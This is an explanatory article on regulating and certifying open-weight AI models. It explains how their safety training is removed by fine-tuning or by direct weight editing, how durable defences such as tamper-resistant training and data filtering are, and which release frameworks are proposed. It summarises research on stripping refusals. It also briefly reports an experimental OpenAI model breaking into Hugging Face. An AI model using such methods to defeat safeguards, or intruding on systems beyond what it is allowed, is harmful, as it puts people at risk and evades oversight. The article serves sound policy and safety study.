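# Regulating and certifying open-weight AI models whose safety training can be removed

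## What open-weight models are and why removable safety training is a problem for regulators

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and change it. Most of these models are large language models, which take in and produce text, including working computer code. Developers usually give them safety training, which makes them refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help breaking into a company's network. Anyone who has the weights can remove this behaviour with further training. Regulators therefore have to deal with a product whose developer cannot prevent changes to it or recall it after release.

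### Weights, downloads and the word "open"

To run a language model, software converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many successive layers, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights and makes small adjustments, using an enormous body of text, until the predictions improve. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files that anyone who has a copy can run with free software and enough memory, without connecting to the developer.

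Models vary widely in how much memory they need. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home. That is far too much for a home computer, but a model with eight billion weights, compressed in the same way, takes up about four gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that models with fewer than ten billion weights account for roughly three-quarters of downloads. Most people who want to use the very largest models have to rent servers or go through a cloud company, which is easier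 for a government to find than someone's laptop.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that puts few limits on how people use it. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the weights, the training code and the data, or at least a full account of the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases. None came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Some developers release more, such as a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together. Some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, also have restrictive licences.

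An outside tester who has only the weights can probe a model's behaviour but cannot check how it was trained. But the weights alone are enough to remove its safety training. A licence can forbid harmful use, but nothing in the files enforces that ban.

### What safety training does, and what publication takes away

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. In safety training, the developer gives the model many requests, rewards the preferred responses, including refusals, and adjusts its numerical weights until those responses become likely. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread across the same weights that encode what the model has learned about chemistry or code, rather than held in a separate component. In most cases, safety training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small, chosen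 set of data, changes the same weights and can undo the tendency to refuse, sometimes with only a handful of harmful examples.

A developer that keeps its weights private has a second set of safeguards around the model, which run on its own servers. Publishing the weights removes these safeguards for anyone who runs a copy elsewhere.

| Control | While the developer keeps the weights | Once the weights are public |
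|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer blocks harmful text on its own servers | Anyone running a copy can leave the filters out |
| Identity checks and restricted access | The developer admits some users and turns others away | Every kind of user can get the files |
| Monitoring | The developer logs requests and looks for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
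| Account bans and usage limits | The developer cuts off a user who misbehaves | A person with a copy needs no account |
| Labels on AI-made content | The developer adds a hidden mark to whatever the model produces | Users can run the model without the mark |
| Repairs | The developer replaces the model for everybody at once | Users can ignore the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies go on working |

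According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company first offered the model through its own website and programming interface in late October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November. For about twelve days, Moonshot could have switched the model off for every user. It lost that ability when it posted the weights on Hugging Face.

Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety and governance, and the Chinese developer Z.AI have tried to work out how to manage risk after a model's weights are released. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as the only mitigation that still applies at that stage. This is slightly too strong, because a developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, as the framework itself discusses. But that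 safeguard is also in the weights, so a determined downloader can spend as long as they like trying to undo it.

The external safeguards on closed models can also fail. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers still get past them at a high rate, and some companies sell fine-tuning on closed models, which customers have used to override refusals. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model can fix such a problem after discovering it.

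### One model, four parties

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, gives it safety training, tests it and uploads the weights. The company is the publisher. The website that stores the files is a host, and so is a cloud company that loads Heron onto its servers and sells access to it.

In the first week, a medical software firm downloads Heron, fine-tunes it on clinical notes and sells it to doctors as a note-taking tool. Changing the weights makes the firm a modifier and its version a derivative of Heron. Putting that version into a product also makes the firm a deployer. The firm means no harm, but Tse and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

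In the second week, someone using a pseudonym fine-tunes Heron on a small file of harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and Heron stops refusing. This person, also a modifier, uploads the stripped model to the same website as Heron-Free. A small firm in another country becomes its deployer by using it in a chat app with no filters. A stranger asks the app for help writing malicious software and gets it. After a complaint, the host deletes the Heron-Free page, but three other sites already have copies, and the app keeps running from its own.

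A person with no technical skill can use an open-weight model whose safety training someone else has removed. Few people know how to remove it, and Bengio and colleagues say that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive, but only one person needs to do it. Tse and colleagues sort possible users into four tiers, from ordinary people to groups with the resources of a developer. They argue that the tiers matter most in combination, because a capable team can remove the safety training once and ordinary users can then download the modified model.

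The publisher may never learn that Heron-Free exists. Hugging Face pages can carry a tag that names a derivative's parent model, and Lambert and Brand rely on that tag to count derivatives, but a modifier who wants to avoid notice can leave it blank.

### Where ordinary product regulation breaks down

When governments regulate dangerous products, a manufacturer usually submits a design or a sample, an assessor tests it, and the certificate covers every unit of that type because the units are alike. If a fault turns up later, complaints reach the manufacturer, which repairs or recalls the product. AI audits and safety certificates borrow heavily from this pattern. It rests on several assumptions, and open-weight release weakens some more than others.

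The most basic assumption is that people use the same model the assessor examined. This still holds for an exact copy of Heron. It fails completely for Heron-Free, and it fails to some extent for the doctors' note-taking tool, though nobody can know how far without testing the tool again. Even an exact copy can be used in a setting the assessor never considered. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what the model has permission to do. A model that can only answer questions poses different risks from the same model with access to a computer's files.

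A manufacturer also normally finds out when its product goes wrong. A publisher of weights has little more than a download count, which is a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand explain that automated systems inflate the count by fetching the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it from its own machines may count as a single download.

The publisher can make a limited repair by posting a corrected version, which responsible deployers may adopt. But people who use a model with its safety training removed chose it for that reason, so they are unlikely to want the repair, as a car owner with faulty brakes generally would.

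Open weights weaken recall the most, but they don't eliminate it. Hosts can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. The barrier is probably higher for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, since a person who has the files still needs somewhere to run them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes open-weight models in general as having no "kill switch". Hedlin opposes banning them but concludes that they will probably need a different safety regime from closed models.

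All this rests on the assumption that a single maker is responsible for the product. With Heron-Free, the publisher built the capability, the pseudonymous modifier removed the refusals, the host distributed the files, and the deployer made the model available to the public. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be responsible for the harm in such cases.

Concordia AI adapted a general risk framework, which it had written with the Shanghai AI Lab, to open-weight models. For medium-risk models, the original framework relied on user identity checks, restrictions on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it. Tse and colleagues had to give up all three as main defences in the open-weight version, because each depends on the developer controlling users' access to the model. They relied instead on measures taken before release and on action by hosts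 and other parties.

### What open weights are good for, and who publishes them

Regulating open-weight models is hard partly because they have benefits that a ban would remove. Researchers who study the inner workings of models often need the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims without asking its permission. Hospitals and law firms can run a model on their own premises and keep sensitive data there, and Amazon (2026) says its customers asked for open weights because they wanted this kind of control. People can adapt a model to a language or trade that large companies neglect. Open models can also be cheaper. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a standard index. Open models handle about 20% of usage and earn 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative's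 *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, so a good part of the benefit goes to users. They also give smaller firms and poorer countries a way into a market that a few companies would otherwise control. Open models can also help security teams when other models refuse their requests. Hall reports that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, commercial American models would not analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate.

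Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of a release. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote that report, were describing models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and Tse and colleagues omit that condition. Staff at Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, helped to write the later document.

The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 an independent index ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, about three months behind publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, ranked first among American open-weight models. Even in Amazon's own comparison, Kimi has the best open-weight score on eight of the nine public benchmarks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with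 open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash among the models that Kimi overtook in October. Hedlin also counts Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the capable Chinese models. The main current releases from outside China include Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and, from France, Mistral Large 4.

Chinese models lead in adoption as well. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open language models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, accounts for most of the Chinese total, so the figure reflects popularity more than capability. In February 2026, 70% of new derivative models were based on Chinese ones. Many of the important publishers that a government in Washington or Brussels might want to regulate are therefore in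 another jurisdiction.

Policy proposals differ mainly in which of the remaining points of control they rely on. Some would require developers of the most capable models to test them and get approval before publishing the weights. Others want the law to allow free publication and target harmful uses. A third group would divide the duties among publishers, modifiers, hosts and deployers according to what each can control.

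## How easily safety training is removed, and which safeguards last

Supporters and critics of open release agree that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals and keep most of its abilities. Researchers have shown this repeatedly since 2023 on models of very different sizes. They have had far less success building safeguards that survive attempts to remove them. The best results so far come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which works well for some kinds of knowledge but, on present evidence, poorly for skills such as hacking.

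### Two ways to remove refusals

One way to remove safety training is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples, so researchers often measure how well a safeguard resists removal by the number of steps needed to remove it.

The other way to remove safety training is to edit the weights directly, without training the model on harmful answers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. Safety training changes many weights, but their combined effect on refusal seems to depend largely on one pattern of internal activity. Without that pattern, the model is much less likely to refuse.

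The first experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so they used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent under $200 to remove the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, one of the strongest open-weight models of its day. The modified model refused about 1% of harmful requests in their tests.

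Removing the safeguards from a leading open-weight model now costs more, but the price is still small. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), which discusses tests by the American developer Anthropic, puts the cost for Z.AI's GLM 5.3 at about $1,200. Stokel-Walker reports that the stripped version complied with every harmful request in one set of those tests. Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.AI. It also runs Claude on its own servers, where it can add filters that no publisher of weights can impose, so the comparison probably reflects the type of release as well as the care each company took.

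### A test of 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against nine kinds of tampering, most of them hostile and some using only harmless data. For each model and kind of tampering, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging one.

Hossain and colleagues scored the answers to harmful requests between zero and one, with high scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. An attack counted only if the model's result on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model may stop refusing but also stop being useful. When they dropped this condition, one attack gave a Qwen model with eight billion weights a high harmfulness score but cut its knowledge test result from 59% to 18%.

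Even with the condition in place, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Models with seven or eight billion weights and no added defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores with little loss of ability, as Qi and colleagues had found three years earlier.

The 21 models are less varied than their number suggests. Five are versions of a single Llama model to which researchers had added defences, and many of the others come from the same family. None has more than about eight billion weights. Models of that size account for most downloads, but they are far less capable than the ones that worry governments. In early tests on larger models by Hossain and colleagues, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight Llama model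 under the same kind of attack.

That is still far fewer than the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But size alone doesn't seem to deter people from modifying a model. By 11 November 2026, a week after Moonshot's deadline for posting the weights, Stokel-Walker had found someone advertising an unrestricted version on Hugging Face.

Stripped models are common there. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 in July 2026, based on the tags modifiers attach to their own uploads. This is only a rough guide to supply, because it leaves out untagged models and may include duplicates, and it doesn't measure how many people use them. Their quality also varies. One modifier says their stripped version of GLM 5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

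### Why the knowledge survives

Safety training is easy to remove because it usually leaves a model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain. A little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, has learned from thousands of pages about network security. Safety training teaches it to refuse requests for help with attacks, but the knowledge stays in its weights, and Heron still uses it when an administrator asks how to protect a network. Someone who removes the safety training therefore only has to change how Heron responds, without teaching it anything about security. This is why removal can cost a few hundred dollars when the original training cost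 millions.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference between the dangerous capabilities a model shows with its safeguards intact and those it shows after they are removed. The researchers compared Llama and Qwen models with half a billion to 405 billion weights on tests related to biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and found that the gap was wider in larger models.

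Suppose a small model and a large one both refuse 95% of dangerous questions, but without refusals the small model would answer 20% correctly and the large one 70%. The two would look equally safe in a test of refusals, but someone who removed those refusals would gain far more from the large model. Larger models know more, and their refusals are about as easy to remove. More ordinary refusal training therefore does little to reduce this difference. A developer has to make the refusals much harder to remove or keep the model from acquiring the dangerous capability.

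### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In their method, the developer repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning during training, measures how much harmful ability each attack recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less. The developer also trains the model to keep its ordinary abilities. In the original tests, the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

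The result did not hold up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat defences of this kind, and that the usual tests make safeguards look more durable than they are. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using the method in their experiments. They cite this re-test and another from 2025, which found that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

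Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, see the same pattern across the field. The inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers attack such defences, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. This is partly because each method trains the model against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different kind.

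A related approach, called unlearning, tries to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. The developer trains a finished model further until it no longer gives correct answers on a dangerous subject. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger versions, scrambles the internal activity that the subject normally produces and leaves the activity for harmless subjects unchanged. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone standard unlearning methods within dozens of steps. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge and found that circuit breaking rapidly failed even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary text unrelated to biology. That text would not have retaught the model the subject, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

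Hossain and colleagues tested defended versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the weights that each defence's developers had published.

| Version of the model | General knowledge score before tampering | Worst harmfulness score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | About 45% | 0.88 |
| A newer form of circuit breaking | About 45% | 0.87 |
| Tamper-resistant training (Tamirisa and colleagues) | About 18% | 0.76 |

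The newer form of circuit breaking preserved the model's abilities but gave almost no protection against hostile tampering. Tamper-resistant training gave some protection but cut the model's score on the knowledge test by more than half. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few people would choose such a model, and a determined attacker could still get a score of 0.76 from it.

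Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to below 10%, yet attacks still brought back harmful answers.

The defences did better against a weak attack, in which training lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful. After careful tuning, one defence lowered a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it lowered a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. When Hossain and colleagues returned to the strong attack, the score was 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence. The weak attack is closer to what happens when a firm fine-tunes on data it has not checked properly. Tamper-resistant training could therefore help the medical software firm that adapts Heron, even if it would barely slow the person who set out to make Heron-Free.

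### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out.

Their filter had two stages. The first let through any document containing fewer than two words from a list of specialist terms, which was over 90% of the total. In the second, a small language model classified the remaining documents by whether they concerned the unwanted subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list caught, which was between 8% and 9% of all documents and included a good deal of harmless biology.

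O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with biology questions that experts had chosen as safe stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance on the harder form of the test, but they did just as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed from the training data, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million word fragments. The models still resisted relearning the knowledge, and did so for more than ten times longer than models with earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

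Data filtering is harder to undo than refusal training because the modifier has to teach the model the missing subject, rather than just restore access to knowledge it already has.

These results call for caution because the models were small and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make them competitive. They stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the stand-in questions. Larger models may learn a subject from fewer examples, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models would need much stricter filtering. A developer may also not discover until the end of a long training run that its filter missed something, and might then have to start again.

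The clearest weakness of filtering training data is that someone can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models knew little about the subject but could answer well by reading the summary. Circuit breaking helped by interfering with the models' ability to use the text. But none of the models they tested resisted fine-tuning combined with the supplied text, whichever defences the models had.

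How much this matters depends on what an attacker can find. Many models now come with search tools and can look up missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, in which case the model may add little. Casper and colleagues suspect, however, that a model trained on a subject would get more out of a search than one that wasn't, just as human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. If they are right, filtering training data would still reduce what an attacker gets from a model with web access.

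O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing true information with false information. They had another model rewrite the biology texts with errors and added the results to the training data, because false information might be harder to correct than missing information. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect texts made the models more familiar with biology and better at guessing on the tests.

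Filtering training data also works better for some kinds of harm than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can give lasting protection when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when the target is a narrower topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering also proved ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which the company deliberately fine-tuned for harmful tasks before release, as *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to tell whether filtering failed because the approach is flawed or because it was done poorly.

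### Hacking skills and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Both have to find a flaw in a program before they can exploit or repair it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026 provides some evidence.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's models got better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training, although the company had not set out to teach them hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training, and to security exercises in the final stage, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

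It then compared that version with one trained without the cuts. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model got the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published one solved 81%. For comparison, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's rival open-weight model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

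The cuts made a real difference, since the published model failed about twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, the model's predecessor. The new model gained 48 points with the cuts and would have gained 57 without them. Most of the improvement probably came from general progress in programming and in carrying out long tasks, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

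The experiment also used a weaker form of filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever the older model had learned about security. Filtering from the beginning might have lowered the score further. But much of the skill needed to attack software is also needed to write and debug it, so a developer that filtered out all of that skill could not sell the result as a coding model.

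Neither of Moonshot's figures measures how well the cuts would survive fine-tuning. Someone with the weights could add security exercises back through fine-tuning, starting from a model that already solves 81% of the tasks. According to Maier, Moonshot instead defends the release by saying that the model is less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Whether these reasons justify the release depends on how much danger it adds, which is a separate question from whether the filter worked.

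### The price of an attack

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in a model's weights. A developer can at best make harmful changes expensive or tedious. Attacks are usually measured in fine-tuning steps, which can make them sound more expensive than they are, because even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks, which failed, took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, well within the means of a small company or a determined individual.

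Collecting the right training data may be a bigger obstacle. Removing refusals requires a few examples of compliance, which are easy to write, but restoring a missing branch of biology requires a large collection of specialist text and enough knowledge to choose it well. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier this is in practice. The barrier is probably higher for a novice than for a laboratory, and it falls for everyone once someone publishes a model with the knowledge restored.

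One proposal for avoiding the problem is to publish most of the weights and keep the rest on the developer's servers, so that every copy needs a connection to work. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and so far have done so easily when it was small. Constant traffic with the server also slows the model down. Another proposal is to lock the model to particular secure chips, which many smaller users could not afford. A third is to publish the weights in encrypted form, so that the model runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, which is tens of thousands of times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro has.

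Casper and colleagues do not count any of these as open-weight release in the usual sense, because nobody outside the developer could run the whole model independently. They suggest them as temporary stages, in which a developer can watch how people use a model and improve its safeguards before publishing everything. Moonshot had a simpler opportunity of the same kind during the twelve days when it offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own services.

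## The case for testing and approving models before their weights are released

Companies that oppose restrictions on open weights accept the main fact behind the case for prior approval. In an industry letter defending open models, published by Microsoft (2026), they concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should still allow open weights, while supporters of prior approval think someone should test the most capable models before the weights are public and be able to stop a release.

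### The argument from irreversibility

The argument has five steps:

1. After a publisher releases a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.
2. Anyone with a copy can remove the safety training cheaply, and enough fine-tuning can defeat any other safeguard in the weights.
3. The decision to release is therefore the last one that affects every user.
4. That decision should depend on what the model can do once someone has stripped it, because some people will use the stripped version.
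5. The publisher should not decide alone, because other people bear most of the harm if the decision is wrong.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The third is slightly too strong, because hosts can delete copies of a model and cloud companies can refuse to run it. But those measures only affect people who use those services, while a decision not to publish the weights affects everyone.

As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. This doesn't make publication wrong, but it does make releasing a dangerous model a worse mistake than delaying a safe one. If the publisher of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, holds it back for a month without good reason, users lose a month, whereas the publisher can't take Heron back if it turns out to be dangerous after release.

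Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that Heron with its safety training removed would enable an attack costing $10 billion, and that testing would catch the problem half the time. On average, testing would then prevent $50 million of damage (1% × 50% × $10 billion), so it is worth doing if the tests and the delay cost less than that. The benefit falls towards zero if attackers can already get an equally capable model elsewhere. The argument is therefore strong only for the few models that might add a lot of danger.

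The fourth step is worst-case testing, in which assessors remove a model's safeguards, train it for harmful tasks and measure how well it does. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, in which assessors only send the model requests and read its answers, show the least an attacker could get from it. They want assessors to have full access to the weights and to try everything a modifier might, including fine-tuning, direct editing and merging the model with others. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the model's training, its tools or how they release it.

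OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss, by fine-tuning the model to be harmful. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Other people have since published hundreds of versions with the safety training removed, so OpenAI was right to test for this. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the process and made the decision, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. This is the best evidence for the fifth step, since one company's caution achieves little if its competitors can skip the test.

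### Options between open and closed

A model that fails a test for full release could still be released in a more limited way. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiers of release. A developer would have to show credible evidence that it can manage a model's risks before opening it, and more capable models would face stricter conditions.

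Most models would remain free to download. If a leading model crossed a danger threshold but was useful to science, the developer could give the weights only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank does with health data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled system where they can experiment with the model without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to share in any of these ways, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

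The sandbox is probably the safer of the two restricted options, because verified access puts copies of the weights on many computers, and a single leak would make them public. But some research requires changing the weights freely, which a sandbox may not allow.

Özcan and colleagues would have AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the thresholds for the tiers with specialists in fields such as biology. A developer could then submit a safety case, which sets out specific claims about a model's safety with the evidence and reasoning for each.

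Agreeing on the thresholds may be hard. Özcan and colleagues compare a US National Academies report on biological weapons with one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Both reports found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised biology software and sounded fairly relaxed, while RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. A regulator could get a lenient or a strict threshold depending on which experts it asked.

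### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 also bases how a model is released on how dangerous it is. It covers only models close to the best available in areas such as hacking and biology. The developer assigns each model to one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from stripped versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and basic safety measures |
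| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosts take further measures | Releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted users or offers it only through a hosted service |
| Red | The risk is unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend action by hosts and others.

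The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope with the harm. The risk is too high when the first three factors together exceed what society could cope with. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. That may be acceptable for a company's internal decisions, but a law that let officials block a release would need more precise criteria.

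Tse and colleagues note that the same model could be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. But when a developer publishes weights, people in both countries can download them. A cautious developer would have to judge the release by the countries least able to cope with it, and the framework has no rule for doing so.

Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can solve at least 70 out of 100 hacking tasks. Heron solves 40 as released, because it refuses many of the others, but 75 after someone removes its refusals and trains it on hacking. Users of a closed Heron would mostly get the version that solves 40, but if the weights were open, some would get the version that solves 75. An assessor who tested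 only the released version would need a threshold of 40 or lower to classify Heron as dangerous.

Worst-case testing removes that part of the problem, because the assessor measures the 75 directly. A second reason for a lower threshold would remain. A closed model's developer can exclude some users and monitor the others, while anyone can download open weights, so the same ability is more likely to reach someone who will misuse it. If assessors test the stripped model and also apply a threshold that already allows for stripping, they will count the first reason twice and block models that are safe enough to publish.

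The framework's yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights because its restrictions work only while the developer controls access, which ends if it publishes the weights. A staged release can give the developer information and give defenders time to prepare. But unless that information or preparation reduces the danger, the delay does not make the model any safer to release.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

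Z.AI used this approach for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. On 14 August, Z.AI announced that because the model was so good at this, it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI then opened its hosted service more widely and published the full weights last.

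Z.AI also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Delaying the release of a model's weights can let defenders use the model before attackers do and fix some of the flaws it would help attackers find. eWeek also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

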